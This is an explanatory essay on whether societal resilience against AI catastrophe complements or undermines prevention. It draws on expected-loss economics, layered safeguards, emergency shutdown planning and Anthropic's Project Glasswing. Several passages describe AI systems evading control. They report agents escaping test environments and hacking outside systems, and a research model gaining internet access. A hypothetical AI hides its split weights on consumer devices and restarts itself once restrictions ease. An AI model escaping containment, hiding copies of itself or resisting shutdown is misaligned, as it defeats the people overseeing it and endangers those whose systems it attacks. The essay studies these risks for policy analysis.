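# Does Investing in Societal Resilience Against AI Catastrophe Complement or Undermine Prevention?

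## What resilience and prevention are, and how one can affect the other

Societal resilience against AI catastrophe is a society's capacity to withstand a disaster that AI systems cause or help to cause, and to rebuild afterwards. Prevention is the effort to stop such a disaster from happening. Governments, foundations and AI companies now spend on both. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether spending on resilience strengthens or weakens prevention. The disagreement is partly about terms, because writers draw the line between resilience and prevention in different places and use "complement" in two senses.

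Three kinds of disaster come up most often in discussions of AI catastrophe. In a biological attack, someone uses an AI system to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen. In a cyberattack, someone uses one to break into the computers behind power grids, hospitals or banks. In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's direction, and people can regain control only by making extreme sacrifices, or not at all. Some of these disasters would be recoverable, meaning that society could rebuild. Others would be unrecoverable, such as those that cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI.

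Prevention covers every measure that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, including limits on training or release, bans, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Control is the part of prevention that keeps AI systems, or access to them, under human direction. Resilience is society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm once dangerous AI capabilities exist or an incident has begun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these four by function. Resistance lowers the likelihood or severity of a shock before it arrives, absorption keeps essential services running during the shock, recovery restores normal life after it, and adaptation changes society so that the next shock does less damage.

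Research agendas contain many examples of prevention and resilience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) prioritizes filtering training data and monitoring AI agents while they run. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) discusses models that refuse harmful requests and developers who restrict access. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls for secure supplies of food, medicine and power.

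| | Prevention | Control (a part of prevention) | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Filtering weapons-related material out of a model's training data | Offering a risky model only through the developer's own servers, where the developer can block requests | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics |
| Cyberattack | Training a model to refuse requests for help with an attack | Closing the accounts of customers who break the rules on hacking | Offline backups from which a victim can rebuild without paying a ransom |
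| Loss of control | Alignment research | Watching AI agents as they run, with the means to stop them | Food, medicine and backup power for a population whose networks are down |

### Measures that fall under both heads

The table separates resilience from prevention more cleanly than the literature does. In DNA synthesis screening, for example, companies that sell DNA to order check each order for dangerous genetic sequences before filling it. This looks like resilience because it leaves AI models unchanged, but it also looks like prevention because it stops an attack before anyone falls ill.

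The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) lists screening as a resilience measure, under "resist". The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), a method for scoring how ready a country is for AI risks, places screening under "adaptive capacity", which includes measures to reduce the likelihood of harm as well as its severity. The Singapore document, also by Bengio and colleagues, names screening and training-data filters as priorities for biological security, but places research on screening in its resilience chapter.

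The use of "control" has also changed. In engineering, it means managing a system's behavior to get a desired outcome despite disturbances. According to OECD's *Strengthening global AI safety*, the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus used "control" for a category that included research on societal resilience. The 2026 edition makes resilience a separate pillar, on the grounds that growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone is not enough.

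Bernardi and colleagues distinguish the two more clearly. They describe a chain of events in which developers build an AI capability, it spreads to users, and someone uses it in a dangerous way, causing an initial harm and then wider damage. Measures that act on the first two steps are "capability-modifying". Measures that act on later steps are "adaptation", and resilience is a society's capacity to adapt. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defense), or plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief gains less (remedy). Under this scheme, DNA screening is adaptation because it doesn't change which AI capabilities exist or who has them. A criminal penalty for misusing AI also counts as adaptation, though most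 people would call it prevention.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes prevention of a catastrophe, response to it before it becomes global, and resilience, which here means only the last barrier between a global catastrophe and extinction. The paper adds that the boundaries are not sharp and that one activity may help at several stages.

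If "resilience" includes screening, which is also a form of prevention, then the claim that resilience lowers the chance of catastrophe is true by definition, whereas the same claim about vaccine stockpiles would need evidence. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) warns that the term could become an empty buzzword. The simplest way to avoid this is to ask whether each measure changes the probability of a catastrophe, the damage it would cause, or both.

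### Two senses of "complement"

In everyday use, two measures complement each other when both help, as seat belts and speed limits do. Most writers on AI resilience mean only this. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a "crucial complement" to modifying capabilities because safeguards fail and models spread. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the objectives of prevention and resilience as complementary, since prevention reduces the probability of a catastrophe and resilience raises the chance of avoiding an existential outcome if a catastrophe occurs.

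Economists use "complement" more narrowly. Two measures are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Substitutes can both be worth having. A good smoke alarm makes a fire extinguisher less valuable to a household, but it may still be wise to own both.

So someone who says resilience complements prevention and someone who says it substitutes for prevention may agree on every fact. They really disagree only if both are using those words in the economic sense.

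### The expected-loss model

Economists have studied this kind of choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished "self-protection", which lowers the probability of a loss, from "self-insurance", which lowers its size. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) gives the example of computer security, where firewalls and staff training are self-protection, while backups and disaster recovery are self-insurance. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to whole countries, using the example of an island that can build dikes to make floods rarer or stockpile food to make each flood less harmful.

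Let x be spending on prevention and y spending on resilience. Let p(x) be the probability of a catastrophe, which falls as x rises, and L(y) the loss if the catastrophe happens, which falls as y rises. Then:

Expected loss = p(x) × L(y)

The value of a little more prevention is the resulting fall in probability multiplied by the loss, or −p′(x) × L(y), where p′(x) is the slope of the probability curve. Resilience lowers L(y), so it also lowers the value of additional prevention. If the loss is 100, cutting the probability by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by 1. If resilience has already brought the loss down to 60, the same cut reduces it by only 0.6. Prevention also makes resilience less valuable. Backups, for example, are worth less to a firm that hackers rarely get into. In this model, then, prevention and resilience are substitutes at the margin, although each reduces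 expected loss.

A government should usually fund both prevention and resilience. Expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage it would cause, so cutting either by a tenth cuts expected loss by a tenth. With a fixed budget, the next dollar should go wherever it makes the larger percentage cut, and because the easy gains on each side run out, the best plan usually includes both. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the same practical advice for extinction risks. Resilience does weaken the case for prevention when a government decides how much to spend on prevention compared with schools or roads, because a treasury that believes society could withstand a disaster has less reason to pay to avoid it.

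The total value of a measure also differs from the value of doing a little more of it. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) holds that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, but that some failures are inevitable and accounting for them changes where extra effort does the most good. Both claims can be true if a field has already put most of its effort into prevention and very little into response, which is how Mengesha describes AI companies' safety policies.

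The answer also depends on how the planner measures risk, and expected loss is only one option. Chong examines Value-at-Risk, a measure from finance of how large a loss could be at a given level of confidence, such as 99%. At that level, a disaster with a probability below 1% doesn't affect the measure, however severe it would be. A planner who uses Value-at-Risk never needs to combine prevention with damage reduction. The best plan is to reduce the probability to the threshold, to reduce only the damage, or to do nothing. Under Tail Value-at-Risk, which averages the losses in the worst cases, the best plan can combine the two. An official who asks only whether the odds of catastrophe are "acceptably low" reasons much like the Value-at-Risk planner, and will see little point in resilience once the odds are that low.

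Two things can change the substitution result. Both make the probability of catastrophe depend on resilience (y) as well as prevention (x), so p(x) becomes p(x, y).

Resilience can make a prevention measure usable. An emergency shutdown of networks is of little use if no leader dares to order it, and Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order one if they know society would survive it. That would make the shutdown plan more valuable, but resilience also reduces the loss that prevention avoids. If resilience cuts the loss by 40%, each percentage point of avoided probability is worth 60% of what it was. The prevention measure must then become more than 67% more effective for its value to rise overall. A measure that was nearly useless before could easily improve that much, but one that already worked well may not be able to.

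The other possibility is moral hazard, a term from insurance for people's tendency to take more risk when something shields them from part of the consequences. In the model, resilience then lowers L but raises p, so the net effect can be good or bad.

Moral hazard normally involves a second party, such as an insurer who pays for the policyholder's carelessness. Ihori and McGuire find that a country can create a similar problem for itself. On the island, if floods come every other year, each dry year has to provide for one wet year. If dikes make floods come every eleventh year, ten dry years share the burden, so the same stockpile costs each of them a tenth as much. But if one ministry builds dikes and another fills warehouses, and the dike-builders take the cost of the stockpile as given, they ignore this saving and build too little. In the extreme case, where the country can insure itself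 fully at a fair price, the dike-builders see no remaining loss to prevent and build nothing.

Ihori and McGuire call this "self-inflicted moral hazard" and conclude that governments tend to pay too much attention to insurance and too little to reducing risk. Their conclusion is theoretical and assumes that ministries do not share information. It also seems at odds with Mengesha's account of AI policy, where prevention gets most of the attention. The mechanism still matters because separate offices with separate budgets can produce it without anyone being reckless.

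### A worked example

The model so far has only one catastrophe, and the argument over AI changes once there are two. Suppose a recoverable catastrophe has a probability of 4% and would cause a loss of 100, while an unrecoverable one has a probability of 1% and would cause a loss of 1,000. Suppose also that resilience cuts the recoverable loss by 40% and does nothing for the unrecoverable one. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones.

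| | Recoverable | Unrecoverable | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without resilience | 4% × 100 = 4 | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 14 |
| With resilience | 4% × 60 = 2.4 | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 12.4 |
| With resilience, and both probabilities 13% higher | 4.52% × 60 = 2.7 | 1.13% × 1,000 = 11.3 | 14 |

If the recoverable catastrophe were the only one, resilience would reduce expected loss from 4 to 2.4. Risk-taking would have to raise the probability by 67%, from 4% to about 6.7%, to cancel that gain. If both catastrophes are possible, a 13% rise in both probabilities would cancel it, because most of the expected loss comes from the unrecoverable catastrophe, and resilience doesn't reduce the damage from that one.

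By the same arithmetic, the substitution effect is weaker. A prevention measure that cuts both probabilities by a tenth is worth 1.4 without resilience and 1.24 with it, a drop of about 11%, compared with 40% in the single-catastrophe case. Someone who fears mainly unrecoverable disasters therefore has good reason to worry that resilience will make people careless, but little reason to worry that it will make prevention less valuable.

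The rise in risk that would cancel the benefit of resilience depends on how bad one thinks an unrecoverable catastrophe would be. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that on many moral views extinction is far worse than the deaths alone, because it also removes all future generations. If the unrecoverable loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, a rise of 1.6% in both probabilities cancels the benefit.

Two assumptions in the example favor the pessimist. One is that the extra risk-taking raises both probabilities equally. Companies might grow careless about cyberattacks, which they expect to survive, but stay careful about loss of control. If only the recoverable probability rises, the threshold goes back to 67%. The other is that resilience does nothing against the unrecoverable case. Gruetzemacher thinks it could help, by turning situations in which regaining control is "impossible" into ones in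 which it is merely "extremely costly". If resilience also shifted a fifth of the unrecoverable probability to the recoverable case, expected loss would fall to about 10.5, and both probabilities would have to rise by a third to cancel the gain.

The share of catastrophes that society could survive is a misleading way to judge a policy, because it can fall even when the policy makes everyone safer. In the example that share is 80%, since 4 of every 5 points of probability are recoverable. If prevention halves the recoverable risk to 2% and trims the unrecoverable risk to 0.9%, the survivable share drops to 69%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point more generally, cautioning that measures that mostly stop recoverable events can make the remaining catastrophes look worse while total existential risk falls.

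### The questions that divide the positions

It is unclear whether resilience works at the severity people fear, or, in the model's terms, whether y affects the unrecoverable case at all. Gruetzemacher hopes it can work through engineering, such as power stations that humans can shut down by hand and autonomous machines that cannot act without a cryptographic key. Evidence is thin even for milder disasters. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. When Gandhi and colleagues tested their scoring method on Australia, they could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough.

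Another dispute is about how rivals would respond to a country's resilience. The simple model has one decision-maker, but the probability of an AI catastrophe also depends on what other states do. If one country becomes better able to survive a disaster, a rival might relax, or it might speed up its own AI program because it suspects that the country is preparing to take risks at the rival's expense.

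Resilience can also change how the governments, companies and voters it protects behave. The example shows that its value depends heavily on how much more risk they take and which risks they become careless about. On the numbers above, resilience would still be worth having if risk-taking rose by 10%, but not if it rose by 20%.

Finally, resilience may take money and attention from prevention. The expected-loss formula leaves this out because it accounts for what the measures achieve, not what they cost. Chong describes three possibilities for a firm's computer security. If prevention and recovery share a budget and staff, more of one leaves less for the other. If a single upgrade serves both, doing them together is cheaper. If separate vendors supply them at independent prices, neither affects the cost of the other. A laboratory that tracks new pathogens and also checks DNA orders would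 resemble the shared upgrade. A foundation with a fixed sum for AI safety is like the firm with one budget.

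## The case that resilience completes prevention

The argument for funding both prevention and resilience starts from the limits of prevention. Bernardi and colleagues, who make the argument most fully, expect restrictions on AI to cover a shrinking share of the danger as AI gets cheaper, so other measures will have to cover the rest. They still want to keep the restrictions, whereas the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan want governments to rely mainly on resilience.

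The cost of training a model to a given standard has fallen quickly. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A regulator who sets a fixed limit on capability therefore has to police more developers, including smaller ones, every year, and perhaps eventually individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider that impractical and undesirable. A limit that applies only to the most capable models of the day is easier to enforce, but it lets through older capabilities that are still dangerous.

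Safeguards on models have gaps too. Some developers release models without any. Small teams can cheaply remove them from a model once they have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights also leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after the company offered it to researchers. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. On this view, restricting a frontier model mostly delays wider access to its capabilities, and society should use the delay to build resilience.

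Prevention can also fail before a developer releases a model. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. According to Axios, it had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The owners of those systems had no say in how either company contained its models and could rely only on their own security.

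These incidents are good evidence that containment at the source can fail, but weaker evidence for resilience, because OpenAI responded to the September failure with more prevention. It halted the work, cut frontier training off from the live internet, and set up a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The same difficulty affects the Singapore Consensus's case for resilience, which rests on the growing number of incidents. The Singapore Consensus reports, for instance, that users can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. But it also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers lacked the incentives to use them. If companies skip precautions they already have, making them take those precautions may cost less than building resilience. The argument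 for resilience is stronger for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the copies can't be recalled.

### An attack on the power grid, step by step

Bernardi and colleagues also apply their scheme of avoidance, defense and remedy to a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. They note that such groups may be more willing than states to attack because they are harder to hold accountable and have less to fear from retaliation.

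Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt. Governments can agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and get better at spotting intruders who are already inside a utility's network. Defense tries to stop an attempted attack from succeeding. The utility can use AI to find and patch flaws in its own software, and utilities can share warnings so that an attack on one alerts the others. Remedy limits the harm after a blackout. Hospitals switch to backup power, crews who have drilled for it restart the grid, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

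The framework is useful mainly because it makes a planner assume, at each step, that the previous step failed. A country might find that it has invested heavily in patching but has never practiced restarting its grid. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures to show how the framework generates ideas, and don't claim that any of them is worth its cost.

Bernardi and colleagues also treat adaptation as a continuing process in which a society identifies risks, chooses responses, puts them in place and checks whether they worked. This can be slow, as it was with smoking, where societies took decades to act after the dangers were widely understood. They worry that AI could create problems faster than institutions can respond. Partly for this reason, they recommend staged release, in which a developer makes a model available to progressively larger groups. This limits access and gives everyone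 else time to prepare.

### Defense in depth and shared failures

Engineers use the term "defense in depth" for putting several safeguards between a hazard and a disaster, so that no single failure can cause one. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe resilience as a societal layer of this defense, behind developers' safeguards and risk management.

Layered safeguards are appealing because their failure rates can multiply. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters what users type, and monitors what the model does, and each safeguard fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%).

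The failures may not be independent. A thief who steals the model's weights can run the model without the filter or the monitor, and can retrain it to stop refusing. Suppose the chance of such a theft is 2%, and each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall. In the 98% of cases without a theft, each fails about 8.2% of the time, and all three fail together in about 0.05% of cases. Adding the 2% gives about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% expected if the failures were independent.

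The table compares two ways to add one more layer to this example. The first is a fourth safeguard on the model, as good as the other three but just as exposed to theft. The second is a societal measure that fails half the time, for reasons unrelated to theft.

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail, if failures are independent | Chance that all fail, with a 2% risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Three on the model | 0.1% | 2.05% |
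| Four on the model | 0.01% | 2.00% |
| Three on the model and one societal measure | 0.05% | 1.03% |

If all failures were independent, the fourth model safeguard would be the better choice. Given the risk of theft, however, it adds almost no protection, while the mediocre societal measure halves the danger. This is probably the best argument for resilience as an extra layer, because a hospital generator works the same way whether the attacker stole a model, downloaded one or jailbroke one.

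However, societal measures can fail together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when airports reopened fairly quickly but flights stayed delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. AI may create more links of this kind. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid and communications networks, while AI depends on data centers, power, water and telecommunications. A blackout may take down the cloud-based AI system that a utility planned to use to restore power.

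The 50% failure rate in the table is also a guess. Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that preparation reduces damage and speeds recovery, which is some reason for optimism, though none of it concerns AI. Some defensive work could backfire, because a tool that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. In biology, Bengio and colleagues cite a study which concludes that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

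### Making a shutdown survivable

An extra layer of protection reduces risk, but in the expected-loss model it makes the other layers slightly less valuable. The claim that resilience strengthens prevention depends instead on preventive measures that are hard to use without resilience, chiefly emergency shutdowns. A government can realistically order dangerous AI systems shut down only if hospitals, power and payments can run without those systems.

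Gruetzemacher describes what such an order might involve. An AI system operating outside human control would depend on data centers, networks, robots, factories and electricity, and containing it means cutting off some of these. The mildest class of measures disrupts no more than a single data center. The next shuts down whole cloud regions, breaks up networks or disables robots. The most severe shuts down power and production, and the resulting loss of medical care, food and water could harm billions of people. Gruetzemacher proposes that a government use each class of measures only when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the containment itself would cause.

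If containment does less harm, leaders can justify using it earlier, when they are less certain that a threat is real. Suppose an uncontrolled AI system would cause a loss of 1,000 if the threat is real, and a shutdown would certainly stop it but would cause a loss of 400 whether or not the threat is real. Leaders who want to minimize expected loss should order the shutdown only if they think the threat is at least 40% likely to be real. If stockpiles and backup systems reduce the loss from a shutdown to 100, that threshold falls to 10%.

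Now suppose the chance, given the evidence, is 20%. Without the backups, a shutdown costs 400 to avoid an expected loss of 200, so the leaders should not order it and the ability to order it is worth nothing. With the backups, a shutdown costs 100 to avoid the same expected loss, so the ability to order it is worth 100. The backups make that ability more valuable, so they are a complement to it in the economist's sense. They also do not reduce the loss of 1,000 that the shutdown prevents, so nothing offsets the gain.

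The difference matters because leaders would probably have to decide on poor evidence. Gruetzemacher thinks the most severe measures require very high confidence that the threat is real, and concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. With the lower threshold, leaders who act at 10% will order more shutdowns that turn out to be unnecessary, though each of those would do less harm.

A shutdown may also have to last a long time. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that has split up its weights and hidden them across many consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system once governments relax their restrictions. Ending containment before removing such a threat would bring back the original danger, so countries need preparations that last longer than a weekend. Gruetzemacher suggests starting with food, because researchers have already studied how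 to feed people after a global catastrophe, although no state has acted on their findings.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes this "resilience to containment measures" from resilience to scenarios in which regaining control would otherwise be impossible. The second kind is mostly engineering, and it may be more important because it bears directly on the unrecoverable case. But it is also a form of control, so it is hardly surprising that it supports prevention. Backup food and power are a better test of whether resilience supports prevention, because nobody would otherwise class them as AI safety measures.

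Gruetzemacher also suggests that resilience could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because the system would face a more credible threat of containment and more uncertainty in its plans. This argument is speculative and assumes the system would weigh its chances and back down if they looked poor.

The main argument also has weaknesses. Preparation could plausibly embolden leaders, but Gruetzemacher gives no case in which it has. The mechanism does not apply to automatic circuit breakers, which trip without anyone's approval. A shutdown in one country would also not stop copies of an AI system running abroad, a problem Gruetzemacher acknowledges and leaves for later work.

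The ability to shut AI down will shrink by default. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. An AI failure at a water utility may cut off the water supply, while one at a bank may just send a customer a needless fraud alert. Pendleton and colleagues argue that safeguards have to go in now, while companies are still building, because adding them later could be prohibitively expensive.

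Running essential services without AI takes people who know how to do it. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, calls for programs that preserve human skills in critical sectors even where AI has improved the work. Price gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that few people still learn. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, US states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep their unemployment benefit systems running. Price worries about mistaken forecasts of automation and does not discuss emergency shutdowns, but such a reserve would be just as useful during a shutdown. Without it, a hospital might have backup power but nobody on duty who could manage its pharmacy by hand.

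### Buying time for defenders

Prevention can also make resilience more valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. This program, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic said it had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it wanted to give defenders a "durable advantage".

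Restricting access is a form of control, and patching is a form of resilience. Each makes the other more valuable. Restricting access delays attacks, which gives defenders time to patch before an attack, when a patch is worth more. Without patching, the delay would only postpone the harm.

Defenders need a lot of time. According to Anthropic's first progress report, researchers by convention publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users can install the patch before attackers learn of the flaw. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on June 9, nine weeks after Glasswing began. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so some restriction remained, but from then on defenders' head start depended partly on how well those safeguards worked.

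Outside reviewers have questioned how much defenders did with the time. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. The security company VulnCheck reviewed it in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and counted 37,966 findings as of early November, of which the ledger marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Some findings were also dubious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

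These figures probably understate what Glasswing achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's own dashboard, concluded that part of the criticism holds and part misreads the numbers. Outsiders can measure only the open-source findings, because the ledger does not show when a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches its own software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that at least 129,000 flaws had been verified under the program by October, far more than the ledger lists. The ledger is also a poor record of timing. VulnCheck itself complained in September that Anthropic updated it only in occasional batches, and that its entries did not add up to the 421 fixes the company claimed.

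Other critics doubt that there was much of a head start to use. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details others would need to check. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If so, restricting Mythos kept attackers from using a model better at exploiting flaws for a while, but the tool it gave defenders for finding flaws was not clearly better than those already on the market.

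Glasswing is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for the results. Open-source software, at least, seems to be short of people who can check reports and write repairs, and restricting a model doesn't supply them. Another month of restricted access would help a project with paid maintainers much more than one that already has a backlog of several hundred reports. The same may be true of power grids and factories. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, the OT Cyber Coalition warns that attackers are using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defenses can keep up. It asks Congress and the administration to make operational resilience a central aim of AI security policy.

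### The assumption that behavior stays the same

The most serious objection to this case is that it ignores how people react to the layers. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while "holding fixed" which capabilities developers create and how far they spread. If a better-protected society lets developers build more dangerous systems or release them more freely, the definition leaves that effect out. The arithmetic of layers also assumes that the people who run one safeguard work just as hard after someone adds another.

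Supporters cannot easily dismiss this, since they count on some of the same reactions. Bernardi and colleagues say one advantage of adaptation is that it can make the open release of model weights less harmful, and so help society gain the benefits of openness. They therefore expect resilience to change how AI spreads. Gruetzemacher's argument about shutdowns likewise depends on leaders being more willing to shut AI down once they feel protected, but that feeling could also make them more willing to allow it.

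Supporters can reply that holding capabilities fixed isolates one effect, as an economist studies a price change with incomes held constant, and does not predict that capabilities will stay fixed. They can add that much of the spread of AI models will happen anyway as training gets cheaper, so a society that declines to prepare would face the same models with fewer defenses.

Supporters of resilience can also accept that people will react to being better protected, but argue that the reaction is usually too small to matter. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Bernardi and colleagues, uses the example of road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drunk driving reduced deaths by more than the additional driving increased them.

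The more effective a societal measure is, the more it would have to weaken prevention to cancel its own benefit. A measure that stops half of the disasters that get past prevention is still worth having unless it makes prevention fail twice as often, and few people would expect it to cause that much carelessness. But society survives road deaths and learns from them, and a measure may be much less effective against a worse disaster. If it would stop such a disaster only one time in twenty, prevention would have to fail only about 5% more often for the benefit to disappear.

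## The case for resilience instead of restrictions on AI

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience should be the main defense against the misuse of AI. They doubt that nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities) can delay the danger by more than a few months. They also think enforcing it would give governments too much power over what people may build and publish.

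The essay builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Both transformed society, so "normal" does not mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they are describing how AI and society affect each other, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

Their argument about misuse is separate from their better-known argument about jobs. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because firms must first build products, reorganize work and deal with regulators. Attackers can skip those steps, so the case for resilience depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how much society does to help the defenders.

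### Thompson's case for restrictions

Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised *AI as Normal Technology* as one of the wisest things written about AI, then asked what would follow if it were wrong. Thompson agreed that new technologies normally displace some jobs and set off contests between attack and defense that settle down without destroying the world. But while cars changed the world, Thompson wrote, they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Many technologists expect AI systems to become good enough at writing code that each model builds a better one, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, has put the chance of reaching that point by 2028 at 60%. Dangerous capabilities could then appear faster than laws and governments can adjust, and the first country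 to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson also stressed that new capabilities can surprise even the companies that build the models, with cyberattacks and biology as the leading worries. In Thompson's view, such a technology "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. This is a serious challenge to resilience, because people who can't foresee what the next model will be able to do can't be sure of building the right defense in time, whereas a power to block a release works against dangers of any kind.

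### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson did not say exactly which restrictions the government should impose, so Kapoor and Narayanan supply their own definition of an extraordinary intervention. It has three marks:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity before anyone has shown that it does harm. This is harder to justify when a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A limit on releasing a model falls on the developer and on its law-abiding users, while the criminal is someone else.
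- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these three marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as mild and potentially useful, because it can give defenders time. They also call US export controls on AI chips modest, but they object to what governments would have to do after those measures failed to stop the spread of AI.

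They use nuclear nonproliferation to show how much effort enforcement can take. It has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make or obtain. In their view, AI has no such bottleneck because the main techniques are public and rival states can match the best models within months. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, and restricting them can slow the training of new models. But once someone has published a model's weights, others can copy them and run the model on far less hardware than it took to train.

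To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license new models, restrict open-weight ones and limit access even to models that stay on their developers' servers. It would have to do the same for the next powerful digital technology. Kapoor and Narayanan already see a worrying sign in the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether, for instance, they would limit the movement of AI researchers between countries.

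The three marks help measure a restriction's drawbacks, but they aren't enough to judge whether it is justified. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, want better screening of DNA orders. A law requiring it would have two of the three marks, because it would restrict sales before any attack and burden companies and scientists who have done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably reply that the burden is small and that a legislature can pass such a law in the ordinary way. But Thompson could defend a narrow limit on the most dangerous models with the same two arguments.

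Kapoor and Narayanan also object that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat the whole system, leaving a country that had relied on it with few other defenses. Prevention can therefore cause complacency, just as resilience can. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but not against having them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access may help in the short run, so they are closer to Bernardi and colleagues than the phrase "instead of restrictions" suggests. They differ from supporters of nonproliferation mainly on whether governments should keep tightening the limits as models improve.

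### Two precedents from computer security

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years programs have been better than people at finding software flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine treats the input as an unknown in algebra and works out which values would make the program run each part of its code. Attackers have long been able to download both kinds of tool for free, but the tools mostly helped defenders, who paid for much of their development and knew their own systems better than outsiders did.

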